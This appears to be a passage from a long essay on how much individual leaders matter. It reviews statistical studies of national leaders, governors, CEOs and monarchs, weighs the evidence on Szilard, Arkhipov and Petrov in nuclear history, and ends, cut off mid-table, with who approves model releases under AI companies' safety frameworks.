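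For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Some of the differences were large. China's income per person grew 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and 2.4% after that. But in many other countries growth hardly changed, and growth is so erratic that five-year averages vary a good deal even when no leader dies. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes around deaths were larger than chance would produce.

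Their test statistic, J, is the average of the squared changes in growth, each divided by the squared change to expect from luck:

J = (1/Z) × Σ (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T)

Here PRE and POST are average growth before and after a death, Z is the number of deaths, T is the number of years in each average, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth in that country. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years, the denominator is 2 × 36/5 = 14.4, so luck alone typically moves the five-year average by about 3.8 points (√14.4).

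Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31, so the squared changes were 31% larger than expected from chance. To estimate the leader effect, let θ be the standard deviation of leaders' quality, measured in percentage points of growth. Replacing a leader with an unrelated one adds 2θ² to the expected squared change. The excess is 0.31 × 14.4, or about 4.5, so θ is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make a country 16% richer after a decade than under an average leader.

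The evidence for this large effect is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a J this high would turn up 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. A second test, which ranked each change among the other five-year changes in the same country, put that probability at 1.7%. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five years earlier, they found nothing unusual, as expected. Growth was also about as likely to improve as to worsen after a death, so the result doesn't come simply from the disruption of losing a leader.

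Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among the autocrats, growth changed most after the deaths of those who had ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but the level of armed conflict did not.

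This method compares each leader with their actual successor. A positive result passes both of Greenstein's tests, because the successor must have governed differently and the difference must have affected the economy. A result of zero is harder to interpret, because democracies may constrain their leaders or may choose leaders so similar that replacing one changes little. In the equations, similarity shrinks the extra term from 2θ² to 2θ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next, so the term is zero when ρ is 1, however large θ is.

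### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Jones and Olken returned to assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), using failed attempts as the comparison group. Countries where somebody tries to kill the leader differ from calmer ones, but whether an attempt succeeds is largely a matter of luck. Olken's lecture slides, *Leaders and Democratic Institutions*, illustrate this with two American presidents. A bullet killed John F. Kennedy in 1963, while another missed Ronald Reagan's heart by inches in 1981.

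The two economists counted only serious attempts, in which the attacker fired a gun or set off a bomb. Shootings succeed more often than bombings, but a gunman is easier to catch and so has to be more dedicated. Shootings might therefore be more common where the opposition is more determined, and such an opposition could bring political change whether or not the attempt succeeds. To account for this, the economists in effect compared shootings with other shootings and bombings with other bombings.

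Autocracies were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful assassination attempt than after a failed one. In democracies, the leader's death produced no comparable change in institutions. Part of the 13-point gap could come from autocrats who survived and then cracked down on their opponents. Either way, chance differences in whether an attempt killed the leader changed how some countries were governed.

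### Which leaders were good for growth?

Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders in general affect economic growth and try to identify which ones did. They borrow a method for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher whose class does well one year may have been lucky to get good pupils, so the method credits the teacher with only part of the result, and with a larger part when there are more years of data.

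Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, which they also adjust for, the share of above-normal growth to credit to a leader is

σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_N²/T)

where σ_L is the standard deviation of leaders' quality, σ_N is that of yearly luck, and T is the leader's years in office. With the values that Easterly and Pennings use in their simulations, 1.5 points for leaders and 5 points for luck, a leader who serves six years gets credit for 2.25/(2.25 + 25/6), or about 35%. If growth ran three points above normal, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is about one point. The margin of error is so wide, though, that the true contribution could be anything from about −1.3 to 3.4 points.

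Average growth during a leader's term is therefore a poor guide to the leader's quality. In the simulations, judging leaders by average growth produced a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 points when all leaders were assumed to be equally good.

Easterly and Pennings could distinguish a leader's effect on economic growth from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who served at least three years. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, with an estimated contribution of 3.25 percentage points a year over 15 years. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, ranked 186th and was not among the 44, because Chinese growth was very erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. The estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are among the 18 worst partly because the method groups the United States with Europe, which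 was growing fast at the time.

Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the 646 leaders but 36% of the 44 who stood out. This differs from Jones and Olken's finding less than it first appears to. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders' quality varies somewhat more in autocracies, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points against 1.04, although the gap could be due to chance. The effect of yearly luck is also nearly twice as large in autocracies, which makes autocrats' own effects harder to detect.

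### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and there are too few among chief executives for many studies. Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every change of leader and needs only a list of who served when and a yearly measure of the outcome.

1. Calculate how much of the variation in the outcome the leaders' identities appear to explain. The measure is r² = 1 − RSS/TSS. TSS adds up the squared distances of the yearly figures from their overall average, and RSS adds up their squared distances from the average of the leader in charge that year.
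2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country or company, keeping each leader's years together and each term the same length.
3. Calculate r² again, as if the shuffled leaders had really served in those years.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled r² is higher than the real one. If that is rare, chance is an unlikely explanation of the real figure.

Suppose a company's profit grows by 2%, 3%, 2%, 6%, 7% and 1% in six successive years. Leader A runs it for the first three years, B for the next two and C for the last. The three terms can come in six orders.

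| Order of leaders | Share of variation they appear to explain (r²) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (the real order) | 96% |
| B, A, C | 51% |
| A, C, B | 37% |
| B, C, A | 28% |
| C, B, A | 28% |
| C, A, B | 10% |

The six orders have an average r² of 42%, even though five of them credit people with years when someone else was in charge. A high r² is therefore weak evidence by itself. The real order has the highest r² here, but that would happen by luck one time in six, so one company with three leaders isn't enough to draw a conclusion. A second company like this one would bring the number of combined orders to 36, and the chance that the real one ranked first by luck would fall to about 3%.

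Shuffling also accounts for long booms and slumps. If a city's employment rises for ten years, whoever is mayor will appear to explain the rise. Shuffling the mayors leaves the boom in the data, so the boom raises the shuffled figures as much as the real one. In Berry and Fowler's data on large American cities, mayors appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth, and shuffled mayors appeared to explain the same share on average.

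Two leaders who served equally long provide no information for the test, because swapping them leaves r² unchanged. As Berry and Fowler apply it, the test also measures only effects that occur while a leader is in office. It could produce false positives if voters or employers dismiss leaders for bad luck. When Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who had no effect but whose results influenced whether they kept their jobs, the test gave false positives in at most 8.5% of cases, against an intended 5%.

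### From presidents to football coaches

Berry and Fowler applied the test to five kinds of leader.

| Leaders | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 1876–2010 | economic growth | clear effect overall, but none in countries that were always democracies |
| Governors of American states | income, employment, state finances, crime | effects on revenue, federal aid and property crime; none on income or employment |
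| Mayors of large American cities | income, employment, city payroll, crime | no effect on anything |
| Chief executives of large American companies, from 1970 | nine measures of finance and performance | effect on cash holdings only |
| Coaches in six American sports leagues | games won, points scored and allowed | effects on winning in every league |

For national leaders, the test gave nearly the same estimate as Jones and Olken's, using a different method. A leader one standard deviation above average raises economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Berry and Fowler describe this as 24% of the variation in growth, because 1.5 is about a quarter of growth's standard deviation of 6 points. Most research on chief executives uses variance, which is the standard deviation squared, and by that measure the same effect is about 6%, so percentages from the two kinds of study can't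 be compared directly.

Governors are the most informative group about decisions. They differ in how much money they raise and how much they get from the federal government, and removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans hardly changes the result. But these differences don't show up in the state's income or employment. A governor can therefore make different choices than another governor would without changing the larger outcomes those choices are meant to serve.

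A good leader can take years to recognise, even in a field such as coaching, where leaders clearly matter. Of 10,000 simulated leagues in which coaches made no difference, only 5 produced a record as good as Bill Belichick's over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots. But no coach in the history of the National Football League did well enough in his first four seasons to rule out luck. A board judging a new chief executive on two years of results has much less evidence.

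### The dispute over chief executives

Berry and Fowler's result for chief executives is surprisingly weak. They had data on nearly 600 companies, which gave the test more power than it had for national leaders, but eight of the nine measures showed no clear effect. The result on the ninth may be due to chance, because nine independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 37% chance of producing at least one.

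Earlier research had found that individual managers matter much more. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers from one company to another and found that they carried their habits of investment, finance and organisation with them. Executives from older generations were more conservative on average, and those with a business degree pursued more aggressive strategies. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos theorise that managers of a complex business concentrate their limited attention on what they already know best, and that a small difference in expertise can therefore lead two companies to behave very differently.

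Other studies divide the variation in companies' performance among the state of the economy, the industry, the company and the chief executive. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) used 60 years of American data and found that the chief executive's share had risen substantially. In the University of Georgia's *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get*, Quigley put it at about 25%, up from 6–8% in the 1950s and 1960s. These figures are shares of the variation in performance, not shares of profit as stated in the article.

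Researchers dispute the size of the CEO effect. Fitza (2014) argued that chance might account for much of it. Quigley and Graffin (2017) challenged this using a different statistical method, which gave an effect of 22% in real data but only 0.1% in random data, where the true effect is zero. Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter* (dated 2016, earlier than the article it answers) that under realistic assumptions about luck, the effect is almost impossible to distinguish from chance, whichever method is used. Quigley et al. (2021) described growing evidence that the effect is large and differs between countries.

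Passing a test on random data is only partial evidence that a method works, because real companies have long good and bad spells. Berry and Fowler generated data in which each year partly resembled the one before and leaders had no effect. The standard statistical test found leader effects in these data far too often, while theirs did not. If chief executives explained as much as 22% of the variance in company performance, their test would very probably have detected it in their data on companies. But the test misses small effects, so the most likely reading is that differences between chief executives explain a modest part of the differences in performance.

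Chief executives could have only a modest effect on profit and still have strong habits of the kind that Bertrand and Schoar describe, just as governors can set different budgets without changing employment. A modest effect also wouldn't mean that anyone could do the job. Berry and Fowler note that if companies hire well, the people they choose will perform about equally, while a person picked at random might ruin the firm. Mukunda's theory of filtered leaders would also predict that the people chosen perform similarly.

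### Leaders' backgrounds and abilities

Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied what kind of person makes a difference, which none of these methods reveals. For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), they collected the life histories of more than 2,000 national leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes, as were former rebels. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) quotes the book's conclusion that leaders matter "in systematic ways that we can understand".

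Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz applied the same approach to nuclear weapons in *When Leaders Matter* (2015). They found that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion against a state were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Mao, who led a revolution and later started China's nuclear programme, fits the pattern. They suggest that former rebels are used to taking large risks and value national independence highly, so they don't like to rely on an ally for protection.

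Countries don't get their leaders at random, though. A state that has just come through a revolution is more likely to have a former rebel in charge and may also have more enemies, which would give any leader a reason to want nuclear weapons. Researchers can adjust only for the threats they can measure, and they can't measure all of them. Studies of traits are also prone to false positives, because researchers can test so many traits. If they test 20 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% threshold, on average one will appear to matter. Berry and Fowler raise this worry about research on American mayors, where studies of party, sex and race have mostly found no effect.

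Ottinger and Voigtländer studied a setting where something close to chance determined a leader's ability. Between about 1000 and 1800, most European monarchs inherited their thrones whether or not they were fit to rule, and royal families married their relatives for generations without knowing the harm it did. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, and so many of his earlier ancestors were also related that he was as inbred as a child of siblings.

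The economists Ottinger and Voigtländer collected data on 339 monarchs in 13 states. They took ratings of each ruler's mental ability and of the state's fortunes from Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century historian, and added objective measures, such as the land a state gained or lost. Because historians may call a king clever when his country prospered, they used only the part of the variation in ability that inbreeding predicts. A ruler one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%.

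This is valid only if inbreeding affected states solely through their rulers. For example, a dynasty in trouble might have married cousins to keep its lands together, and the trouble rather than the heir might have caused later losses. To guard against this, Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from earlier generations, excluding any added by the parents' own marriage, and the results held.

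A monarch's ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other institutions limited the monarch's power. Jones and Olken found the same contrast between autocrats and democrats in the twentieth century. Ottinger and Voigtländer also cite research in which chief executives mattered less at companies with well-defined governance. Because the pattern appears in very different data, it is more believable than any one of the estimates.

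### How far this applies to AI companies

An AI company's chief executive decides matters such as when to release a model and how much computing power safety researchers get. Growth and profit are poor measures of these choices. The results for governors and for managers who change companies suggest that leaders influence what their organisation does more than how well it performs. A chief executive could delay a dangerous model by months without affecting profits enough for a study to detect.

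Berry and Fowler's method, as they apply it, can also attribute delayed effects to the wrong leader. If one head of a company cuts the safety team and an accident follows three years later under a successor, the method would count the accident against the successor. Berry and Fowler point out that researchers can rerun the test with a delay of a year or two, but that requires knowing roughly how long the effects take to appear.

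The samples also differ from AI companies. Most of the chief executives in them were hired managers, and few were founders with enough votes to overrule the other shareholders. The evidence on autocrats and unconstrained monarchs suggests that such founders would matter more than hired managers do. The analogy is imperfect, because competitors, employees who can leave and governments that can intervene limit founders more than they limited most kings.

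There are also very few frontier AI companies, and some have never changed their leader. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it was founded, and Demis Hassabis has run DeepMind since it was founded. Shuffling the order of leaders can't measure a leader's effect at these companies, because each has had only one.

None of the studies described here measures the traits of AI leaders as a group. Such a study would have to record what each leader believed about the dangers of AI before taking the job, as Saunders did with presidents' beliefs about foreign threats. Even then, the small number of leaders would be a problem. Suppose five of ten chief executives had long warned about AI, and four of those five delayed a release, compared with one of the other five. If the five delays were spread at random among the ten, four or more would fall in the group that had given warnings about 10% of the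 time.

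## Three nuclear episodes in which one person is said to have decided

When only one or two people have ever faced a decision, researchers can't average across cases, so claims about it have to rest on documents and witnesses. Some of the most famous claims of this kind come from nuclear history. Popular accounts say that two Soviet officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, each prevented a nuclear war, and that the course of the German atomic project depended on what a few physicists published, withheld or mismeasured.

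### Fission research, 1939–1941

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, physicists understood that the uranium atoms had split. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled Germany in 1933, wanted to keep any such discovery from the Nazis. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the head of the leading French group, and raised the idea of withholding results from journals.

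Joliot's group published anyway, reporting in *Nature* in March that fission released extra neutrons. Szilard's colleagues then cabled a firmer proposal, and the French replied that it was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of related work. In April Joliot's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, compared with a modern figure of about 2.5. That month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the uses of uranium, and official research began.

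The case for blaming Joliot for alerting Germany is weak on both of Greenstein's tests. Another head of the Paris laboratory would probably have published too, since scientists won credit by publishing first. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, also disliked secrecy. Two groups at Columbia had also found the extra neutrons by March, with methods that German laboratories could have copied. Joliot's silence might have gained some months, but Hahn's discovery was already in print and German physicists were bound to look for the neutrons themselves.

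Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's neutron absorption and found it low enough to be promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and it stayed secret.

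German physicists therefore had to measure graphite themselves. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimenters, and Peter Jensen measured its diffusion length, which indicates how far slow neutrons spread through a material before its atoms absorb them. They got about 35 cm, but pure graphite gives more than 50 cm. Absorption varies with the inverse square of this length, so they overestimated absorption by a factor of at least (50/35)², or about two. On their figures, graphite wouldn't work with natural uranium. The project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in occupied Norway, which saboteurs and American bombers attacked in 1943.

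Boron in the graphite most likely caused the error. Boron absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as strongly as carbon does, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption. Nitrogen from air trapped between the blocks is another suggested cause. Szilard avoided the problem because he asked American manufacturers what their graphite contained, learned about the boron, and pressed them for a purer product.

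Not all of Bothe's colleagues accepted his measurement, which weakens the case that it kept Germany from getting the bomb. Wilhelm Hanle, a Göttingen physicist, showed in 1941 that traces of boron and cadmium could account for the result. The historian Mark Walker explains in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that the army's weapons office, which ran the project, considered sufficiently pure graphite too expensive and expected to get heavy water from Norway. Heavy water was also a sound choice physically, and an American reactor ran on it in 1944.

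The German government's priorities mattered even more. In the winter of 1941–42 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave the physicists modest support from 1942. The United States employed more than 100,000 people on its bomb and spent about two billion dollars, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent. Even with good graphite and a working reactor, Germany would have needed huge plants to make the material for a bomb, and nobody in the government was prepared to build them.

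Bothe's measurement therefore probably changed which reactor the Germans tried to build, and perhaps kept them from getting one to work, but it is unlikely to have decided whether they got a bomb. It is harder to judge whether another physicist would have made the same mistake. Anyone using the same graphite would have got a similar reading, though a suspicious physicist could work out why, as Szilard and Hanle did. After the war, Bothe's colleagues had an obvious reason to favour an explanation that blamed the failure on one man's measurement.

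Szilard best meets the test of actor dispensability. He pressed for secrecy before almost anyone else did, and Fermi would have published his figure if Szilard hadn't pressed him. The same objection about cost applies, though, to the effect of keeping the figure secret. Publication would have given German physicists good reason to recheck Bothe's result, but the army would still have had to pay for purer graphite.

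### Submarine B-59, October 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States Navy, which soon blockaded the island, didn't know about these torpedoes. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, American ships and aircraft trapped one of the submarines, B-59, in the Sargasso Sea and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface.

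In the best-known version of what followed, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had broken out and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo. A second officer agreed, but three officers had to consent to the launch, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. At a conference in Havana in October 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

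The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi first made the story public in 1995, 33 years after the event, in a Russian newspaper. He had interviewed Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio-intercept team. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* translates the longer version from Mozgovoi's 2002 book. Orlov described temperatures of 45–50°C, men fainting from the foul air, and explosions that felt like sledgehammer blows on a metal barrel. By his account, Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov did not mention a vote or a lone refusal. Isachenkov's Associated Press report on the book also credited Savitsky with controlling himself.

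Arkhipov gave his only known public statement on the subject in Moscow in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he attacked the newspaper article as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when low-flying aircraft turned on searchlights and opened fire. He said the captain might have dived at once, and nobody below would then have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or past it. But the lights blinded the captain, so he couldn't give any order, and when his sight returned he saw that the shots were going past. Arkhipov claimed no part in the decision and never said that anyone had ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared.

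Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded one of the other submarines, gave a third account in 2012. As National Security Archive (2022) reports, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov wasn't on board, so his account is second-hand. According to a review in The American Scholar, the historian Serhii Plokhy combines the accounts into a version in which Savitsky nearly fires twice.

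| Account | When the danger arose | What Savitsky ordered | What prevented a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov, 1995 and 2002 | before surfacing | preparation of the nuclear torpedo | he calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov, 1997 | after surfacing | nothing, because he couldn't see | he saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |
| Ketov, 2012 | after surfacing | a dive and preparation of the torpedo | the blocked stairway, and Arkhipov calling him back |
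| Plokhy's history | before and after surfacing | the torpedo, and later a dive in order to fire it | Arkhipov the first time; a blocked hatch and an American apology the second |
| Popular version | before surfacing | a launch, with one officer agreeing | Arkhipov's refusal |

The sources also disagree about what authority Arkhipov had. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* gives the usual version, in which a captain needed the consent of all three senior officers to fire, and notes that the details are controversial. In the National Interest's *Exposed*, two officers would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. In Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), the arms-control specialist Michael Krepon described a private pact among the three men to fire only if they were unanimous.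 Krepon added that oral histories are only as reliable as the storytellers' memories.

Other evidence suggests that none of them was authorized to fire. Jan Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compared the Russian memoirs with American naval records. Mozgovoi's sources told him that only a special order from the minister of defence could release the nuclear torpedoes. The captain of another of the submarines, B-130, ordered his torpedoes prepared, apparently to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the nuclear torpedo warned that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). But the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. The Russian files that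 might settle the question are still secret.

A rule requiring Moscow's permission would be a strong safeguard only if officers obeyed such rules under pressure. On the same day, other Soviet officers disobeyed Khrushchev's order not to shoot down American U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recounts how a missile crew there tracked a U-2, couldn't reach the commanding general, and got permission to fire from his deputy. They shot the plane down, killing the pilot, and Moscow punished nobody.

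Several of the details about B-59 are doubtful. Drent points out that Orlov, the main source, was a young intelligence officer, and that the Tracker aircraft said to have strafed the submarine's wake carried no machine guns. The other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given the order Orlov remembered. It is also unclear whether Savitsky knew what the explosions meant. Drent writes that Savitsky had received the American signalling procedures from Moscow, but the Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never got them. However, two more crew members, the commander of a torpedo unit and the head of navigation, later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, although neither witnessed what happened on the tower.

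The lack of any mention in the early records proves little either way. The commanders' draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, doesn't mention any incident on B-59, but the commanders had good reason to hide a captain's loss of nerve from their superiors. In 1997, Arkhipov also had reason to protect the reputation of Savitsky, who had died by then.

Historians differ on how close the submarine came to starting a war. Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the story rests on contradictory oral history, and he agrees with another historian that the chance was "exceedingly small". Morgan considers it evasive to reply that nobody knows what would have happened, and concludes that the crisis could easily have led to nuclear exchanges. But Morgan's most detailed scenarios concern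 an American invasion of Cuba, where Soviet troops had more than 100 short-range nuclear weapons, so the crisis could have been extremely dangerous even if B-59 was not the most dangerous part of it.

A nuclear torpedo attack would probably, but not certainly, have been averted without Arkhipov. In Orlov's account, Savitsky might have calmed down anyway, and in Ketov's, the blocked stairway had already delayed the order. The torpedo officer would also have had to obey the order, perhaps without the permission he needed, and the torpedo would have had to work. If it had exploded among the American ships, Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons.

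Testing for actor dispensability means comparing Arkhipov with whoever would otherwise have been aboard B-59. The brigade had spread its staff officers among the four submarines, so this might have been another staff officer or nobody of his rank. Arkhipov was not aboard B-130 or B-36, which American forces also hunted to exhaustion, and neither submarine fired. This is modest evidence that Soviet captains could hold back without him. The comparison is imperfect because both submarines surfaced after Kennedy and Khrushchev had reached their settlement on 28 October, and because neither captain is known to have lost his temper as Savitsky did. Having a calm senior colleague who could speak to the captain as an equal probably did reduce the danger on B-59, but nobody has shown that only Arkhipov could have filled that role.

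Orlov himself thought the main danger was an accident caused by exhausted men and failing machinery, rather than a deliberate launch without orders. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005), Savranskaya, who translated many of these documents, also stressed the broken equipment and unreliable communications. Arkhipov's good judgement could have done little to prevent an accident in the torpedo room.

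### The false alarm of September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge overnight at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow, on 26 September 1983. His team used satellites to watch for American missile launches. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that an alarm reported one missile on its way, and then more, until there were five. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. He told them the alarm was false, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

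Petrov couldn't be sure of this at the time, but he had reasons to think so. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed the five. It was also a tense month, as three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. *The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, an American institute that works on nuclear risks, gives the usual conclusion that Petrov's decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from PIR Center, a Russian policy institute, questions this conclusion and dates the story's popularity in Western media to 1993.

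The evidence for what Petrov did is better than that for B-59. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. He writes in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that a semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm, though it dates it to July. The minister of defence had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer afterwards. Podvig's objection is about what would have happened next.

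Petrov could not launch anything, and he didn't control whether the alarm went up the chain, because the computer sent it automatically once it had classified the signals as an attack. At least three command centres were above his: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the top leadership could have ordered a response.

Podvig also argues that the popular story is wrong that Soviet strategy was launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before any enemy missile lands. The Soviet Union had instead built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. In the 1980s it was working towards being able to launch during an attack, but even that plan required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. At worst, the General Staff and the political leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which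 would have made the forces ready to retaliate. The forces would not have retaliated, because no missiles were coming and so there would have been no explosions.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought instead that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond. Podvig's account of the procedures is more specific, and it explains why they would have waited. But the procedures set out what officers were meant to do, and nobody tested them in a real emergency. Podvig is certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, but he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it.

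The value of the three higher command centres depends on how independently they judged. If each had an 80% chance of spotting a false alarm independently, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the upper two accepted the first one's verdict, all three would miss it 20% of the time. A duty officer who vouched for the alarm would have made each centre less likely to doubt it. Petrov's report was useful even if he was not the last safeguard, because it gave everyone above him a reason to stop and check.

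It is uncertain whether another duty officer would have done the same. Petrov told interviewers that his colleagues were career soldiers trained to follow orders, while he had a civilian education, and that one of them might have passed the alarm on as real. He is the only source for this comparison. Anyone else on duty would also have seen that the system reported only a few missiles and that the radars had not detected any. Petrov may therefore have been unusually willing to contradict the computer, but his action probably did not prevent a war. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed that it did.

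### Checking a story about a lone decision-maker

Retelling can change the facts that Greenstein's tests depend on. Orlov recalled a conversation among three officers. In later versions it became a vote that had to be unanimous, with Arkhipov as the only dissenter. One refusal is enough to stop a launch under a unanimity rule, so this addition makes Arkhipov decisive without any new evidence about what he did. It therefore helps to find the earliest account, ask who was in the room, and be suspicious of a decision procedure that appears only in later versions.

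Witnesses and writers also have motives that can distort their accounts. Radchenko observes that the public wants drama and that historians may exaggerate past dangers because warning people seems responsible. Military men may instead play down the danger. The submarine commanders tried to keep the B-59 incident quiet for almost 40 years, and Arkhipov called the first article about it vile. A denial from someone protecting a colleague or a service should be checked as carefully as a claim of heroism.

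The next check is to suppose that the person had chosen differently and list what else would have had to happen for the outcome to change. In Bothe's case, the German government would still have had to pay for pure graphite and a bomb programme. In Petrov's, three command centres would have had to miss the mistake, and leaders would have had to abandon their own strategy. Each safeguard needs evidence that it would have worked, since the shooting down of the U-2 shows that an order from the top may not be enough. Even if the claim that one person decided the outcome fails this check, a narrower claim can survive it. For example, Szilard kept Fermi's result out of print, and Petrov correctly warned his superiors that their satellites were wrong.

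A decision can also matter a great deal even if it didn't change what happened. Suppose that confirming a false alarm would have carried a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. An officer who rejected the alarm would almost certainly not have prevented a war, but the expected number of lives saved would still be one million.

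## Who is entitled to decide at AI companies and in governments

Accounts of submarine B-59 disagree about how many officers had to consent to a launch. AI companies have written down some of their own rules in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for, what it does when it finds them, and who decides. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They cover frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time.

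AI companies' safety frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Three other companies mentioned something similar, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not.

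### Release decisions at five companies

The table shows the rules at these five companies, as far as they are public. The main sources for the first four are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who else can check or stop it | Who can change the policy |
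|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve in one special case | the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI | "Leadership", on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | the board's Safety and Security Committee | executives and senior staff propose changes, and the committee oversees important ones |
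| Google DeepMind | an "appropriate" governance body | Google's management | Google, which reviews it periodically |
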